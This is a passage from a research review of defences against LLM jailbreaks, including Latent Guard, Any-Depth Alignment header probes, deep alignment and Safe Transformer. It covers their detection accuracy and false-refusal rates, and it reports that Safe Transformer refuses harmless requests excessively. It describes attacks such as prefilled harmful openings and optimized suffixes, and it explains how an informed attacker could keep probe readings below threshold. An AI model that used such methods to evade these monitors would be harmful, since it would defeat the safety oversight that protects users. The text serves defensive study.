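These reductions are large, but Leong and colleagues chose the probe for its accuracy on replies from the suffix and rewriting attacks, then tested the defence on the same attacks. They did not use the role-play prompt to choose the probe, so the drop in its success rate to zero in Gemma is better evidence that the defence works on unfamiliar attacks. Repeated rewriting remained the most successful attack, perhaps because it draws out milder replies, which give lower probe readings.

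The defence needs only one extra dot product per token, so it should add almost no computation. False refusals are a bigger concern, because the reading could cross the threshold at any of the hundreds of tokens in a long reply. Leong and colleagues don't report how often this happens on harmless requests or whether the push makes replies less coherent. They call the method a proof of concept because it leaves the model's weights, and therefore the learned shortcut, unchanged.

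### Checking the request before the reply starts

Latent Guard, a detector proposed by Zhao and colleagues, flags a request if its harmfulness score at t_inst, the last token of the user's message, is positive. The harmful and harmless averages used to compute the score need only 100 examples each, and the model already computes the necessary activations while processing the prompt.

Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's safety classifier. Each cell shows Latent Guard's accuracy and then Llama Guard's, in percent. Bold marks the cells where Llama Guard did better.

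| Prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized suffixes | 100 / 100 | **91.0 / 99.2** | 100 / 97.8 |
| Persuasive rewrites | 41.6 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Adversarial prompt templates | 100 / 76.0 | 100 / 50.0 | **53.5 / 91.4** |
| Harmful requests the model answered | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | **54.6 / 59.4** |
| Harmless requests the model refused | 100 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |

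Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons, most clearly on persuasive rewrites. The jailbreak rows contain only prompts that worked on each column's model, so the columns cover different prompts and we can't use them to tell which model has the best detector.

The last row covers harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused. Latent Guard classified 78.5% to 100% of them as harmless, so a developer could use it to overrule some unnecessary refusals as well as to catch harmful requests.

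The method did much worse on other kinds of text. On ToxicChat, a set of conversations between real users and AI systems, the Qwen2 version caught 34.0% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 19.9% of safe ones. Llama Guard 3 caught 47.2% and wrongly flagged 7.4%. If 100 out of 10,000 requests were harmful, the Qwen2 version would catch 34 of them and raise about 1,970 false alarms. Llama Guard 3 would catch 47 and raise about 730.

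On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 and Llama 3 versions caught between 20% and 53% of harmful texts, depending on the category. Zhao and colleagues raised this to between 83% and 96% by adding a small number of examples from the same dataset, such as 50 sexual texts, to the harmful average. This may also have increased false alarms, because adding sexual texts could move the average closer to harmless texts about sex. They report results only for harmful texts on this dataset, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

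The Llama 2 version seemed to generalize best, catching 80% to 94% of the harmful texts without extra examples. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 represents different kinds of harm more similarly. But this version also flagged 65% of the safe prompts in ToxicChat, so it may just flag unfamiliar text too readily.

### Putting the assistant header back into the reply

Latent Guard decides before the reply starts, so it can't respond to anything the model writes. Some attacks also bypass the usual point of refusal by supplying the start of the model's reply. When Zhang, Estornell and colleagues placed 25 tokens of a harmful answer after the template, refusal on AdvBench fell from nearly 100% to below 10%. The model was predicting its next word from the harmful text rather than from the last template token.

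Any-Depth Alignment recreates the usual point of refusal in the middle of the reply. Its simpler version, called rethinking, works as follows:

1. After a set number of tokens, such as 100, the software pauses the reply and makes a temporary copy of the conversation.
2. It inserts the assistant header into the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens.
3. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software ends the reply with it. Otherwise it deletes the copy and continues the original reply.

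Rethinking requires no training and no access to the model's activations. Zhang and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a hosted model from 2025, by adding an extra assistant turn to approximate the header. The model then refused at least 90% of the time for harmful openings of up to 2,500 tokens. Without the defence, its refusal rate fell to between 0% and 15% as the opening grew longer.

The second version stops the reply if a linear probe classifies the activation at one header token, usually the word "assistant" or its equivalent, as harmful. The model doesn't have to write a refusal first. Zhang and colleagues trained the probes on about 600,000 activations, taken every 25 tokens from the first 500 tokens of each reply.

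On held-out examples, the probes were more than 99.5% accurate across several model families. Probes on the last ordinary token of the reply were consistently worse, possibly because that token's activation mostly has to represent the current text and the next word, whereas the header prompts the model to start a new reply.

In Llama 3.1 8B, inserting any special token from the header worked far better than inserting a newline. If models gathered information equally well at every boundary, a newline should have worked nearly as well. This is some evidence that chat training gives template tokens a special role, although a newline in the middle of an answer is a much weaker boundary than the start of a new turn.

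In Llama 3.1 8B, the header's activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped right after the prompt and separated only as the reply got longer, while the activations at the last ordinary token came to overlap more. Zhang and colleagues conclude that detectors that read only the prompt, such as Latent Guard, are sometimes not enough.

This seems to conflict with the clear separation that Leong and colleagues found right after the prompt, but the two studies used different data. Leong and colleagues used plainly harmful requests and everyday harmless ones. Many of the harmless conversations in the newer study came from real chat logs and a jailbreak dataset, so the prompts may have been harder to classify. The overlap also appears in a two-dimensional t-SNE plot of the activations, but the plot discards most of the information in them, so a probe on the full activations could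 still find a difference.

Another problem is that, according to the paper's appendix, a single GPT model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests wrote all the harmful replies in the training text, while the harmless ones came from public datasets. The probes may have learned to recognize that model's style as well as harmfulness. But the probes on ordinary tokens could have used style too and still did worse, so style doesn't easily explain the header's advantage.

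### Results on harmful openings and jailbreaks

The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B after a 500-token harmful opening, with the range across four sets of requests. It also shows false refusal rates on XSTest, whose harmless questions contain alarming words, and on seven ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and coding.

| Defence | Harmful openings refused | XSTest, false refusals | Ordinary tests, highest false refusal rate |
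|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0–1.3% | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Deep alignment | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Asking the model if its reply was harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% | 13.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (IBM) | 95.6–99.6% | 8.6% | 3.1% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, rethinking | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

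The probe scored best on harmful openings, but the same fine-tuned GPT model wrote both these openings and the harmful training text. A fairer test would use openings from a source not used in the probe's training data.

The XSTest figures may also understate total refusals. Any-Depth Alignment can stop a reply, but it can't make the model answer a question it would refuse on its own. The 0.4% therefore seems to count only refusals caused by the probe, and a user would still encounter the original model's 14.0% refusal rate. Zhang and colleagues describe the deep alignment figure as an increase over the original model, so the total there may also be higher than the table suggests.

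Even so, the low rate of added refusals is encouraging, because the software checks each reply many times. If each check had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 20 checks would be

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%

The measured rates were all below 2%, so the errors must be rarer on these tasks or concentrated in a few replies.

Jailbreaks are a better test of the probe because the defended model writes the harmful reply itself. Zhang and colleagues used four attacks and checked the reply every 25 tokens. The table gives the average success rate on 50 AdvBench requests.

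| Model | No defence | Rethinking | Probe | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 76.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0% | 7.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.0% | 31.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 98.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The probe's results suggest that it detects more than the writing style of one model. Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that the method reduces average attack success to below 3%. That is true for four of the five models on AdvBench, but the averages on JailbreakBench were between 3.5% and 8.0%. Granite Guardian did better than the probe in nine of the ten comparisons across the two benchmarks.

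The two versions differed most in Ministral, where attacks succeeded 60% of the time against rethinking and 2% against the probe. The header's activation showed that the reply was harmful, yet the model often didn't refuse when it continued from that header. This fits Zhao and colleagues' distinction between harmfulness and refusal. It also means that rethinking helps least in models that are already easy to jailbreak.

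The probe's main advantage over an outside guard model is that it uses less time and memory. For a 10,000-token reply, a check took about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes of extra memory, compared with nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes for a guard model. The probe uses less because it reuses the stored computations for the text so far. The comparison assumes that a guard model rereads the whole reply at every check. A guard that also stored its earlier computations might close much of the gap in time, though it would still need memory for a second model.

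Neither version prevents all harmful output, since the model can write some harmful text before the next check. The checks also can't protect a model with public weights, because anyone running it can switch them off. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend the method for models that run on a provider's own servers. They also suggest inserting the header just before an AI agent acts, when stopping the agent could prevent the harm altogether.

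### Training the model to refuse later in a reply

Deep alignment fine-tunes a model so that it can still refuse after it has started to comply. Developers take a harmful answer, insert a refusal at a random point within roughly its first hundred tokens, and train the model on the result. Qi and colleagues proposed this as a remedy for shallow alignment, in which safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply.

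If this training works, refusal should depend less on the template, because the model gets further chances to refuse at positions far from the template tokens. The training also doesn't make the model more expensive to run. However, Zhang and colleagues found that the protection fades as the harmful opening grows beyond the length used in training. The deeply aligned version of Gemma 2 9B refused only about half of the requests after a 500-token opening. Training on longer openings might help, but an attacker could then write an even longer one.

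Zhang and colleagues attribute this limit to conflicting training goals. Ordinary examples teach a model to continue a text smoothly, while deep alignment teaches it to break off in the middle. The longer the harmful text, the more the habit of continuing may dominate.

Deep alignment's effect on jailbreaks depended heavily on the model. It reduced their average success rate on AdvBench from 47.0% to 12.0% in Llama 2 7B, but only from 76.5% to 62.5% in Gemma 2 9B. In Gemma, it helped against optimized suffixes but did little against attacks that reword the request. Those attacks may never produce the abrupt change from compliance to refusal that the training examples contain. After deep alignment, Llama 2 also refused more harmless requests. In Gemma, 50 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca undid most of the gains.

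### A separate safety bit

Safe Transformer replaces an implicit signal spread over many activations with a single number that developers can read and set. Feng and colleagues inserted a new module halfway through Llama 3.2 1B. The module computes a safety score z from the prompt and converts it to a bit:

s = 1 (safe) if z > 0, and s = 0 (unsafe) otherwise

The upper layers of the network receive this bit and use it to decide whether to help or refuse.

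Training had two stages. In the first, the module learned to classify 18,000 safe and 18,000 unsafe prompts. In the second, Feng and colleagues paired each of 9,000 ordinary prompts with a helpful answer when the bit s was 1 and a stock refusal when it was 0. Because the prompt was the same in both cases, the model could learn which response to give only from the bit.

Setting the bit by hand to s = 0 made the model refuse every XSTest prompt, harmful or not. With s = 1, it answered 95.2% of the harmless prompts and refused 39.0% of the harmful ones, close to the original model's 94.8% and 42.0%. The model still refused many harmful prompts when the bit marked them as safe, so its original refusal mechanism must still work alongside the bit.

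When the module set the bit itself, the model refused 99.5% of harmful prompts but answered only about 32% of the harmless ones in XSTest. For example, it refused to explain how to "kill a Python process", a routine programming task. XSTest is meant to be difficult, but a model that refuses this many harmless questions would frustrate many users.

This overcaution also makes the results on attacks less impressive. Across three sets of harmful questions and four prompt formats, Safe Transformer reduced the average attack success rate from 24.1% to about 2.2%. Fine-tuning the original model on the same helpful answers, without the new module, reduced it to 16.6%. Safe Transformer's main failure was on one set of questions with an added suffix, where attacks succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with 5.8% for the ordinary fine-tuned model.

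The module also made the model less capable. Accuracy fell from 36.1% to 24.0% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and from 46.2% to 41.7% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Feng and colleagues partly blame the lack of mathematics in the training data. But ordinary fine-tuning on the same helpful answers lowered the GSM8K score only to 33.6%, so most of the loss probably came from the module or how they trained the model to use it.

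The design seems to make the template tokens less important for the new decision. Feng and colleagues got nearly identical results whether they read the score at the end-of-turn marker or averaged it over the whole prompt. In a normal chat model, only the last token of the message and the tokens after it can draw on the whole message. The new module lets every token draw on every other token, so the end of the prompt no longer has that advantage. This is the most direct attempt to remove the structural reason for relying on the last tokens, but the evidence comes from one model with 1 billion parameters.

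### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these tests use attacks designed for an undefended model. An attacker who knows about the defence also tries to keep the reading on the harmless side of the threshold.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defences chosen for their scores on fixed attacks can fail against attacks that an automated procedure keeps revising in response to results. Defences for refusal could fail in the same way.

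Latent Guard may be especially vulnerable because it reads the last token of the user's message, which the attacker writes. Zhao and colleagues found that it usually caught optimized suffixes, but those suffixes were optimized only to make the model comply. An attacker could also optimize them to lower the harmfulness score.

Any-Depth Alignment should be harder to bypass in this way. The provider's software inserts the header, and the probe's reading reflects the harmful reply as well as the request. To get past it, an attacker would need a reply that is useful for causing harm but doesn't register as harmful in the model. Unusual formats might achieve this, because in tests by Chua and colleagues, the harm signal was weaker, though still detectable, in replies to requests disguised as code.

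Deep alignment is the only one of these methods that was tested on its known weakness, since the 500-token openings were much longer than those in its training data. Its refusal rate of about 50% in Gemma therefore isn't directly comparable with the higher rates for other defences.

Providers could combine checks, for example by running Latent Guard on the request and the header probe on the reply. An attacker would then have to keep both readings low. But both come from the same model, so a request that the model fails to recognize as harmful could get past both checks. An outside guard model might make different mistakes. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Llama Guard caught far more of the adversarial prompt templates than Latent Guard did in Qwen2.

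All of these results come from models released by 2025, and the two methods that changed the model's weights were tested on models with at most 9 billion parameters. Larger models may represent harm more clearly, which would help the probes. They may also be able to express harmful content more indirectly, which would make an informed attack easier.
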